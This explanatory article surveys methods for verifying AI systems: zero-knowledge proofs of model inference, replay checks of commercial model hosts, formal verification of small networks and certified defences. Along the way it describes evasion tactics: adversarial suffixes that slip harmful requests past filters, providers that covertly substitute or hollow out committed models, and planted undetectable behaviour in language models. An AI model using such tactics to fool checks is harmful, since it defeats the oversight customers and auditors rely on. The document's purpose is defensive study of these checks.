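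Some applicants to the US diversity visa lottery suspected favouritism. Winners could face reprisals from people who believed the visa was a reward for secretly helping the US government. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors led the State Department to announce incorrect results. The department couldn't answer these doubts by publishing everything, because applicants wanted their applications kept private and the draw was not repeatable anyway.

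Kroll and colleagues proposed a redesign that would work roughly like this:

1. Long before anyone applies, the department publishes a commitment to its software and a random number of its own.
2. People apply, and the department publishes a commitment to the data in their applications.
3. Officials draw a second random number at a public ceremony, or trusted outside organisations supply one.
4. For each entry, the software combines the department's number, the public number and a fingerprint of the application. The result is a seed, a number from which the software calculates all its random choices for that entry.
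5. The department announces the winners. It also publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software produces this result from the committed applications.
6. Entrants check the proof. In a dispute, a court or auditor can open the commitments, repeat the draw and check that the software follows the law.

The department must choose its own number and finalize the applications before the public draw. Otherwise, it could try thousands of numbers until a friend won, or add spaces to a friend's address until the fingerprint gave a winning place.

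In a variant, the institution publishes only a commitment to its own number and keeps the number secret until after the draw. Anyone who rigged the public ceremony then couldn't predict who would benefit. Rigging is a real danger. An employee of the association behind several US state lotteries was convicted of tampering with the computer that drew the winners. Kroll and colleagues recommend mixing random numbers from several sources, because the result is unpredictable as long as at least one source is.

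The redesign leaves one large gap, because the department could enter people who don't exist and give their winning places to anyone it liked. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove there were no extra entries, though some secure voting systems have ways to do it. The department would also have to build all of this into the lottery from the start, because a badly designed system can't produce the evidence afterwards.

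### Checking a long sum with a few questions

The lottery software does little arithmetic, but a language model with 7 billion weights does about ten trillion multiplications to process a text of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). A customer who wants to check the result can't repeat all these multiplications and usually isn't allowed to see the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the proof systems for such models and identifies three recurring building blocks: commitments, sumcheck and lookup tables.

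The provider first commits to the model's weights and the intermediate results of the calculation, using a type of commitment that it can open at chosen points without revealing the rest.

Most of the multiplications belong to long sums of products, such as a neuron's inputs multiplied by its weights. The sumcheck protocol lets a customer confirm a sum without adding up its terms. Suppose the provider claims that

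g(x, y) = x + 2y + xy

adds up to 7 over the four combinations in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the claim is true. The customer can check it as follows:

1. The provider leaves x open and adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1. This gives 3X + 2, which it sends to the customer. The customer tries 0 and 1, gets 2 and 5, and confirms that they add up to 7.
2. The customer picks a random number, say 5, and calculates 3 × 5 + 2 = 17. The provider now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 17.
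3. The provider sends g(5, Y), which is 5 + 7Y. The customer tries 0 and 1 again, gets 5 and 12, and confirms that they add up to 17.
4. The customer picks another random number, say 3, and calculates 5 + 7 × 3 = 26. This must equal g(5, 3), which is 5 + 6 + 15 = 26, so the customer accepts the claim.

The customer calculated g only once. With 30 variables, the sum would have over a billion terms, but the protocol would take only 30 rounds.

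Suppose the provider falsely claims that the sum is 8. In the first round it has to send a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 8, such as 4X + 2. At 5, this line gives 22 instead of 17, so the provider has to defend a second false claim. It could send 5 + 12Y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 22. But at 3 this line gives 41, and the customer finds that g(5, 3) is 26.

Two different lines meet at one point at most, so the lie goes undetected in a round only if the customer happens to pick that point. Many systems pick from about 2²⁵⁶ numbers, so hitting that point by chance is practically impossible. They also work with remainders after division by a large prime, so the numbers don't keep growing.

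In a real proof, the customer doesn't need the weights for the last step. The provider uses its commitments to prove the final value, and random masking hides the rest.

Sumcheck works for addition and multiplication, but neural networks also use functions such as exponentials. For these, the provider proves that every input-output pair appears in a public table. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, used tables with 65,536 entries and found almost no measurable effect on how well several small language models predicted text. NanoZK also proves each layer of the network separately, so several computers can work on the proof for one answer at the same time. To link the layers, the proof for layer 4 must start from the same committed values with which the proof for layer 3 ended.

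### What the proofs cost

Customers can often check these proofs in seconds or less, but producing them is slow. This table lists times reported by the developers of several systems and collected by Xia and colleagues. The hardware and settings differ, so the times are only a rough guide.

| What the provider proves | Size of model (weights) | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through a text of 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
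| A whole generated answer | 270 million | about 0.7 seconds per token |
| One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| That one training step protected the privacy of one example | up to 11.2 million | 0.34 to 8.5 seconds |
| The model's score on a text of 512 tokens chosen by an auditor | 13 billion | 131 seconds, for part of the calculation |

The 803 seconds (just over 13 minutes) cover a single pass, which produces only one new token. Newer systems prove a whole answer at once instead of starting again for each token.

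The proofs are slow partly because AI chips are built for approximate arithmetic on small numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic, often on very large ones. The provider also has to account for every intermediate result. Proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so the software has to handle the layers one at a time to fit the work on one chip.

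Xia and colleagues also ran several of the systems themselves. The developers of the fine-tuning system had reported that proving a step took about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Xia and colleagues measured between 5,000 and 11,100 times for the model with 7 billion weights, depending on the length of the text. The absolute time is much less of a problem for small models. The team proved a training step for a linear model with 17 weights in about a tenth of a second, so proving time need not stop a lender that uses a simple formula.

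The company Attestable reports 53 tokens per second on a single data-centre chip for Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights. That is about 37 times the rate in the table for a model less than a hundredth of the size. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable describes these as alpha results. By 12 August 2026 it had not named its proof system or published anything that would let others repeat the test. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether a dishonest provider could make a false proof that passes.

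Such a review can find serious problems. In one public program for proving language model answers, Xia and colleagues could change the model's weights and the proof still passed, because the code didn't tie the weights to the claim.

### Proofs about training

A proof of inference connects an answer to a committed model, but it doesn't show how the developer made the model. A developer that also wants to prove it trained the model on the data it announced needs a proof for every training step, including the backward pass, which computes how to adjust each weight. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a system that needs about 15 minutes per step for an image network much smaller than today's language models.

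Fine-tuning is easier to prove, especially low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The provider can commit to the original weights once and reuse that commitment. Xia and colleagues found that opening the commitment took about 11.5 seconds per step for the 7-billion-weight model, regardless of the text's length.

Other proofs cover a single property of the training. In differentially private training, the algorithm limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise, which makes it harder to work out whether a particular person was in the data. A provider can prove that it did both without revealing the examples.

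Liang and colleagues prove how well the finished model performs and leave out the training process. The auditor first chooses the type of test, such as predicting text or refusing harmful requests. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer runs the model on the texts and proves the score. The time in the table covers the main operations in a language model, and the auditor can verify the proof of those operations in less than half a second.

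The same commitment could also show that a customer's answer came from the model the company tested, if the proof of the answer and the proof of the test score both refer to it.

A company could publish a commitment to each calculation as it goes and later prove only the ones an auditor picks. By the same arithmetic as for failure rates, a random sample of 300 would probably catch a company that cheated on 1% of its answers. The company would have to publish the commitments before it learned which answers would be checked. Otherwise, it could do the calculations honestly for those answers only.

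### Checking parts of a calculation

Anchuri and colleagues save more time by checking only parts of each calculation. The provider commits to the activation of every neuron. The checker picks a random neuron in the last layer and asks for its activation, inputs and weights, which must match the provider's commitments. If the inputs and weights don't produce that activation, the checker rejects the answer. Otherwise, the checker picks one of the inputs and repeats the test on the neuron that produced it, working back to the first layer.

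They first tried testing neurons at random throughout the network, but this missed substitutions because the differences between models appeared mostly in the later layers. Following a path from the answer back to the question worked much better. In their experiments with an image classifier and a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, this method always detected models that behaved very differently, and it also detected several attempts to forge the activations.

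With this method, the provider can produce the evidence in milliseconds instead of minutes, but the checker gets a weaker guarantee. The method can detect a model that behaves very differently, but it may miss a small change, and nobody has proved that every possible forgery would fail. It also reveals some weights and activations, so unlike a zero-knowledge proof, it isn't fully private.

### Replaying an answer

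Someone who has a trusted copy of a model can test a provider without any cryptographic proof, by running the same prompt on both and comparing the answers. But the answers often differ even if the provider is running the same model, because computers round numbers differently depending on their hardware and how many other requests they are handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness turned off, and gave 80 different answers.

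The Token-DiFR method allows for these differences. To choose the next token, a language model gives each possible token a score, called a logit. The software usually adds random noise, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. A checker who knows the seed used to generate the noise can reproduce it.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and there are two possible tokens. The first has a logit of 2.0 and noise of 0.1, for a total of 2.1. The second has a logit of 1.5 and noise of 0.9, for a total of 2.4. The checker's copy picks the second token. If the provider did the same, the divergence is 0. If the provider claims that its model picked the first token, the divergence is 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3.

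One such gap proves little, because a rounding difference can occasionally change even an honest provider's choice. The checker therefore averages the divergence over many tokens and compares the result with averages from trusted runs. This takes less computing time than generating the answer again, because the checker's copy of the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on three models. The table gives results for the hardest one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the honest runs came from two types of chip. Each figure is the probability that a batch of tokens from an altered system has a higher average divergence than an honest batch. Random guessing would score 0.5.

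| Tokens in batch | Wrong seed | Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | Model's working memory stored in 8 bits | Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

With 300 tokens, the score for the 4-bit weights was already above 0.999. The small change in temperature was much harder to detect, but a few thousand tokens were enough when the provider and the checker used the same hardware and software.

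A simpler test measures only how likely the provider's tokens are, on average, according to the trusted copy. It doesn't need the seed, but a provider can fool it. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model until this average matched the original's. The simpler test then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the substitution.

Token-DiFR only works if the checker has the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models, though a company could use it on its own servers. The provider also has to accept a seed and disclose how its software chooses tokens. A customer can avoid these requirements by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness in choosing tokens, but a dishonest provider could run the correct model only for those requests. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test speculative decoding, a common way of speeding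 up answers in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

### What commercial hosts were running

Many companies host the same open models, and customers usually assume they get the same product from each. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of zero. They sent each host the same 2,000 prompts, collected about half a million tokens from each, and compared the divergence of each host's output with that of the team's own reference versions.

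Groq's answers were close to those of the original 16-bit model, as its advertising implied. SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the original model's.

This doesn't show that the last three cheated or gave worse answers. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation format with older hidden instructions, which Karvonen and colleagues think probably explains much of the difference. The test can detect that two services differ, but someone still has to find out why, and customers may not agree on which differences matter.

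Moonshot AI found larger gaps when it compared hosts of its model Kimi K2. On some hosts, the model's tool use was only 61% to 72% similar to that on Moonshot's own service. Providers can also make mistakes without noticing, as Anthropic did in 2025, when a bug in its software went undetected for weeks. The bug sometimes prevented Claude from choosing the most likely token, and some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. A company that regularly replayed a sample of its own answers might find such a bug sooner.

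### Checks without a seed, and trusted hardware

Model Equality Testing, by Gao and colleagues, works without a seed or the provider's cooperation. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the checker sends the same prompts to the provider and a trusted copy, collects many answers from each, and compares the texts position by position. If the provider's answers differ from the trusted copy's more than answers from the same source differ from each other, the provider is probably running something else.

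This makes the test suitable for services that offer only black-box access. But it compares overall patterns, which many different answers can fit, so a provider has more room to cheat than with a fixed seed. Small changes are also harder to detect. A related test, which compares the provider's tokens with the trusted model's rankings, couldn't reliably tell 8-bit models from the originals.

Trusted hardware is another solution. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner can't tamper with, then sign a statement identifying the program. A provider could use such a chip to run a model at close to normal speed and show which model it was without revealing the weights. But the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, adds that the sealed areas have limited memory and are vulnerable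 to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from clues such as timing or power use.

Customers can instead send the same job to two providers and trust that at least one is honest. If the results differ, a referee asks both for their intermediate result halfway through. The first disagreement is in the second half if these match and in the first half otherwise. The referee keeps halving the remaining part until it finds the first step on which they disagree, which takes about 20 rounds for a job with a million steps. It then repeats that step to see who was right. This takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but the job must be run twice, and the method fails if the providers collude.

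### When the proof is valid and the decision is wrong

All these methods provide evidence about which calculation a provider ran. The lender whose formula uses postcodes could still give every applicant a valid proof. Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule good policy.

The calculation may also start from false information. A zero-knowledge proof could have shown that the software calculated Glenn Rodríguez's COMPAS score correctly from his form, even though the form contained a mistake.

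Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider announces a model with a certain design and number of weights, but chooses the weights so that most of the calculation has no effect. The customer gets a valid proof that the committed model ran, even though a much smaller model could have given the same answers. Detecting this requires testing how well the committed model performs, for example with questions chosen after the commitment.

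A provider can also use zero-knowledge proofs to prove some facts about a rule. For example, a lender could prove to each applicant that the decision would have been the same if the application had given a different gender. Each proof covers only one applicant, and proving this for every possible applicant needs other methods. The formula could also still use postcodes, unless a regulator or a court requires the lender to prove something about those too.

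## What can be proved about a model's behaviour on every input?

A lender needs formal verification to prove that a different gender would not change the decision for any possible applicant, because formal verification can cover all the inputs in a region at once. Researchers can now verify many small neural networks and some with millions of weights, but most of the proofs cover only small changes to particular inputs. The methods don't work on today's large language models, although some narrower guarantees apply to them.

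Some properties of the three-weight lending formula can be proved just by looking at its weights. The weight on income is positive, so a higher income can never lower the score. In a neural network, income passes through many weights, some positive and some negative, and nobody can see the overall effect of income by looking at them.

### Checking an aircraft's advice

A verification problem consists of a network N, a region X of possible inputs and a property P that the output should have. The claim to prove is:

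for every x in X, N(x) has property P.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a model's output has a certain property for every input in a given set. For example, the set could contain every image whose pixel values each differ from those of a certain photo by at most 1/255 of the full range, and the property could be that "dog" gets the highest score. The verifier can prove the claim, find a counterexample (an input in the set whose output lacks the property), or run out of time and leave the question open.

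The standard early example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. An earlier design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Engineers trained 45 small networks, totalling less than three megabytes, to imitate it. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, such as a strong left turn. The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score.

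The inputs vary continuously, so simulations can't cover every encounter. Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) wrote a verifier, Reluplex, and checked ten properties of the networks. One was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that these checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished.

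Checking the ten properties on the relevant networks gives 186 problems. In 2026, three verifiers solved all of them, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample shows that a network lacks the specified property, but engineers still have to decide whether the violation is dangerous or the property was too strict.

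### Why some networks take so long

Most of these networks use ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs z if z is positive (the neuron is "on") and 0 otherwise (it is "off"). If we knew which neurons were on and off, the network would reduce to a linear formula, which standard methods could check quickly. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

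Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, and that a fast method for deciding every case would also give fast methods for many other problems, including problems in scheduling and logic. Nobody has found such a method, and most experts think none exists.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In these puzzles, the question is whether some choice of true or false for the variables a, b, c and so on satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 for the one choice that breaks this condition (a and b false, c true) and 0 otherwise. The sum of one such neuron per condition is zero only if the choice satisfies every condition.

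The network could also receive fractions, so it needs a second sum to exclude them. For each variable x, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero if x is 0 or 1 and positive for any value in between. An input that makes both sums zero is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that worked quickly on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

Researchers use networks built in a similar way to test verifiers, because they know the right answers in advance. But NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and a network trained on real data may be much easier to verify than one designed as a puzzle.

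### Proving a bound without trying every pattern

Most verifiers save time by calculating limits on the output. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, where x₁ is between 0.7 and 0.9 and x₂ is between 0.3 and 0.5. It computes d = x₁ − x₂, which is between 0.2 and 0.6, and outputs

ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 0.1).

We want to prove that the output is always positive. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest value at each step:

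1. ReLU(d) is between 0.2 and 0.6.
2. ReLU(d − 0.1) is between 0.1 and 0.5.
3. The output is therefore between 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

This doesn't prove that the output is positive, although the output is always 0.1. It could reach −0.3 only if d were 0.2 in one neuron and 0.6 in the other at the same time. Aws Albarghouthi warns in his textbook, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), that methods based on approximate limits can make "stupid mistakes" of this kind, but adds that they work well in practice.

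Linear bounds avoid the mistake by keeping each limit as a formula in d. Both neurons are on throughout this region, so the first outputs d and the second outputs d − 0.1. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives exactly 0.1.

The calculation is harder if a neuron could be either on or off. Suppose its input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. Its output is then at most u(z − l)/(u − l) and at least αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

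Let d now range from −0.2 to 0.6, and suppose we want to prove that the output is never negative. The first neuron's output is at least αd, and the second's is at most 0.625d + 0.125. The network's output is therefore at least

(α − 0.625)d − 0.125.

The best choice of α is 0.625, which gives a lower limit of −0.125. Interval arithmetic gives −0.5. The linear limit is much closer to the true minimum of 0, but it still doesn't prove the claim.

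The verifier can then divide the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound:

- If d is between −0.2 and 0, both neurons are off and the output is 0.
- If d is between 0 and 0.6, the first neuron outputs d. The range of the second neuron's input is now smaller, so its upper line drops to 5d/6. The output is at least d − 5d/6 = d/6, which is never negative.

Both cases satisfy the claim, so the proof is complete. On a larger network, the verifier sets aside the cases it has proved and keeps splitting the rest. Each split can double the number of cases, so a hard problem can still take days.

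The verifier α,β-CROWN works this way on graphics chips. It adjusts the slopes α to get the tightest limits it can, and uses a second set of numbers, β, to account for the splits.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. Albarghouthi's textbook describes theorems showing that there is a network that behaves almost the same as the original and that simple interval arithmetic is enough to verify, but constructing it may take an impractical amount of work. For the tiny network, an easy replacement is one that always outputs 0.1.

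In practice, networks trained this way are less accurate. Ordinary networks score well over 90% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for two networks trained to withstand small changes in each pixel value. The network trained for changes of up to 2/255 classified 83.5% of the test photos correctly. For 66.0% of all the photos, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of that size would make the answer wrong. For the network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

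### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Researchers have compared their tools in the yearly VNN-COMP competition since 2020. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

Eight teams entered in 2025, but one withdrew. The competition had 16 regular benchmarks, chosen by at least half of the participants, and 9 extended ones. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the competition had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This table shows its 2026 results on five benchmarks.

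| What the networks do | Weights per network | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classify sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Classify photos (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classify photos (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classify photos (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

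The number of weights doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change, while all the vision transformer problems allow every pixel to change slightly. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, also multiply computed values together and use exponentials. Straight lines approximate these operations less closely than they approximate ReLU. The competition's vision transformers are already simplified, with only two or three layers.

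The figures don't show how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary photos, because benchmark designers select the problems. For the vision transformers, they left out photos that a basic method could verify and photos with easily found counterexamples.

Until a new version was released in 2026, the competition's standard format could not express properties that compare several runs of a network, such as the lender's claim about gender. To prove that claim, a verifier shows that two copies of the network always make the same decision when their inputs differ only in gender. The 2026 extended benchmarks included 50 problems on whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that raising an input either never lowers an output or never raises it. Five tools found counterexamples to most or all of these claims.

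AI now helps build the verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck came second in 2026 and settled 3,108 of the regular problems. An older tool from the same university, nnenum, settled 1,378, though it entered only about half as many benchmarks. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck in the regular track and 58 from nnenum.

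### When the verifier makes a mistake

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. One 2025 benchmark consisted of false claims with counterexamples that the usual search methods were unlikely to find. The tool CORA reported proofs of 18 of these claims, and NeuralSAT reported proofs of 12. Under one of the two scoring rules that year, both tools received points for these incorrect proofs.

Other mistakes may go unnoticed, because the organisers usually don't know the right answers. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may have had a better method, but it also gave ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark's designers had warned that it might not expose false proofs, because they had removed most problems with known counterexamples.

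Rounding can also make a verifier's result unreliable. Many verifiers produce proofs that hold for exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the rounding can differ from one machine to another. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but satisfied it on another. A property proved with a very small margin could likewise fail on some computers. For 2026, the organisers fixed the software used to check counterexamples and stopped counting borderline ones against a tool that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise.

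Their long-term goal is to require verifiers to write out their proofs, so that a separate program can check each step. Users would then have to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler, and it would matter less whether a person or an AI model had written the verifier.

### From a network's output to what happens next

An aircraft can follow advice that looks reasonable at every moment and still end up in a collision, because following each instruction changes the situation for the next one. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for tools that verify a network together with the system it controls.

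In one problem, a cruise-control network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the acceleration of a car travelling at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind another car. The car in front suddenly brakes. The tool has to prove that for the next five seconds, the gap never falls below 10 metres plus the distance the rear car would cover in 1.4 seconds. The proof relies on equations for the cars' movement that account for air drag but not wet roads, so it wouldn't apply in the wet.

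Another problem uses nine small networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. Each has three inputs and five layers of 20 neurons. They give an instruction every second, and the pilot can respond with different accelerations. The tool must show that, whichever accelerations the pilot chooses, the aircraft never comes within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of another.

These networks are tiny by current standards. Sasaki and colleagues write that, despite progress over the past decade, the methods still can't handle the very large networks used in many real-world applications.

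### Adding noise to get a guarantee

Randomised smoothing works on networks of any size, because it uses only the network's outputs. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019. To classify a photo, a program makes many copies of it, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs the network on every copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ.

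Suppose the network classifies a noisy copy as "dog" with probability at least p_A, and as any other single class with probability at most p_B. The most common answer is then certain to remain "dog" for every change to the photo smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

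The formula works because a small change to the photo shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the network's answers on them can't differ much. In the worst case, a change of size r lowers the probability of "dog" to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), where Φ reverses Φ⁻¹. In the example, a change of 0.3 could lower it from 90% to 75%, and a change of 0.64 could lower it to 50%, where another class might be equally probable.

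A radius of 0.64 allows only tiny changes when they are spread across a whole image. A photo with 150,528 pixel values, a common size for these networks, stays within the radius if only one value changes by 0.64. If every value changes by the same amount, each can change by at most about 0.0017, less than half of one brightness level on an ordinary screen.

The program also has to estimate p_A from a sample. Because it generates the noise from a known distribution, the estimate has only ordinary sampling error, whereas auditors who sample inputs usually can't say much about conditions missing from their tests. If all of 100,000 noisy copies give the same answer, the program can guarantee a radius of about 1.9 for σ = 0.5, with 99.9% confidence. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes photos harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos, Cohen and colleagues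 could guarantee the right answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the test photos.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote, so it does not cover a network deployed without the noise. Each answer also takes many runs of the network.

### Checking that a contractor trained a good model

Suppose a lender pays a contractor to train a model, and the contractor reports that the model makes wrong predictions for 5% of borrowers and that no model of the same type could do better. The lender can test the first claim on a sample of past borrowers. Testing the second might seem to require enough data for the lender to train the best model itself.

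Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues (2021) studied how an untrusted contractor could prove such a claim to someone with less data. They used interactive proofs, in which a checker questions a prover and is unlikely to accept a false claim. The zero-knowledge proofs that providers use to show which model they ran come from the same line of research.

As a simple case, suppose the model approves everyone whose income is above a cut-off. The contractor points out two groups of past borrowers, each making up 5% of all borrowers. One group earned less than 30,000 and repaid, and the other earned more than 60,000 and defaulted. A cut-off of 30,000 or more wrongly refuses the whole first group, and a lower one wrongly approves the whole second group. Every cut-off is therefore wrong about at least 5% of borrowers. To confirm this, the lender only has to check the sizes of the two groups.

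This saves little data when there is one cut-off. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for a more complicated version with d separate cut-offs, the data needed for training grows in proportion to d, while the data needed for checking grows roughly with the square root of d. They also found a type of model for which checking takes almost as much data as training. Nobody has shown a comparable saving for large neural networks. The method checks only that the model is about as accurate as possible on data like the checker's, so it gives no guarantee about any particular applicant.

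### Models that prove each answer

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train a model to give a proof with each answer. A separate, trusted program checks the proof and rejects the answer if the proof fails.

Researchers tested this on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30, the model should answer 6 and give the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 1 × 84. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 1 × 84, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model answered 3, it could not produce a valid equation, because adding and subtracting multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6.

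The model learns either from examples of successful proofs or by trial and error, with a reward when the checker accepts. It may still make mistakes, and it may fail to prove some correct answers. But the checker won't accept a wrong answer from any model, however its developer trained it. (In more complicated proofs, there is a tiny chance of a false acceptance.)

This approach is attractive for large models because nobody has to verify the network, but it works only if someone can write a checker. People can write one for divisors and for many programs, where a model can write code along with a proof that a tool such as Dafny checks. Nobody knows how to write a checker that decides whether a claimant deserves a benefit or whether a summary of a medical file is fair.

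### Can any of this reach a language model?

A proof about every input would be especially valuable for language models, because theorists have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain planted behaviour that no practical inspection would find. Such a proof is hard to produce, partly because the models are so large and partly because a verifier needs a defined region of inputs to check. For a photo, the region can include every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 1/255, since changes that small don't affect its meaning. A similar region is hard to define for text, because adding one word, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

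The sentence benchmark in VNN-COMP shows one way around this. Its designers wanted guarantees that a chatbot would recognise when a user asks whether it is a robot or asks a medical question on which bad advice could do harm. They made many rephrased versions of each sentence and used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained all the versions. The verifier has to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

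α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, but the proofs cover only the small network. The language model that produces the numbers remains unverified, and it may place a new rephrasing outside the box. A counterexample is also hard to interpret, because it is a point in the box that may not match any real sentence. The benchmark's designers suggest using such networks as filters that screen messages before they reach a larger model.

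A simple enough guarantee can cover a filter of any size. Attackers sometimes get past a filter by adding meaningless characters to the end of a harmful request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) proposes removing tokens from the end one at a time, running the filter on every shortened version, and blocking the request if any version looks harmful.

Suppose the system checks the full request and also the versions with 1 to 20 tokens removed from the end. If an attacker adds 20 or fewer tokens to the end of a request, one of these 21 versions is the original request, so the attack fails whenever the filter would have caught the original. This mathematical guarantee holds even if the filter is a large language model. It doesn't help if the filter misses the original request or if the attacker rewords it. The extra checks also make the system more likely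 to block harmless messages.

The number of checks rises quickly for more flexible attacks. If the attacker can insert up to three tokens anywhere and the final message has 100 tokens, the system has to check 166,751 versions.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that developers of powerful AI should aim for guarantees about its effects on the world. Their proposal has three components:

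- A world model: a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification: a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier: a program that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, as long as the world model is right.

In the cruise control problem, a small example of this approach, the equations of motion are the world model, the minimum gap is the specification, and the competing tools are the verifiers. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend it to much more capable systems. They accept weaker guarantees where a full proof is impossible, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. They also expect AI to help write the models and find the proofs, which people or simpler programs would then check.

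Critics object that nobody can formally specify the properties that matter most. A minimum gap between two cars can be specified in one line, but no one has a formula for "don't harm people" that would cover a general assistant. A mistake in such a formula could let a model satisfy it without doing what was intended, just as a faulty specification let a sorting program return an empty list.

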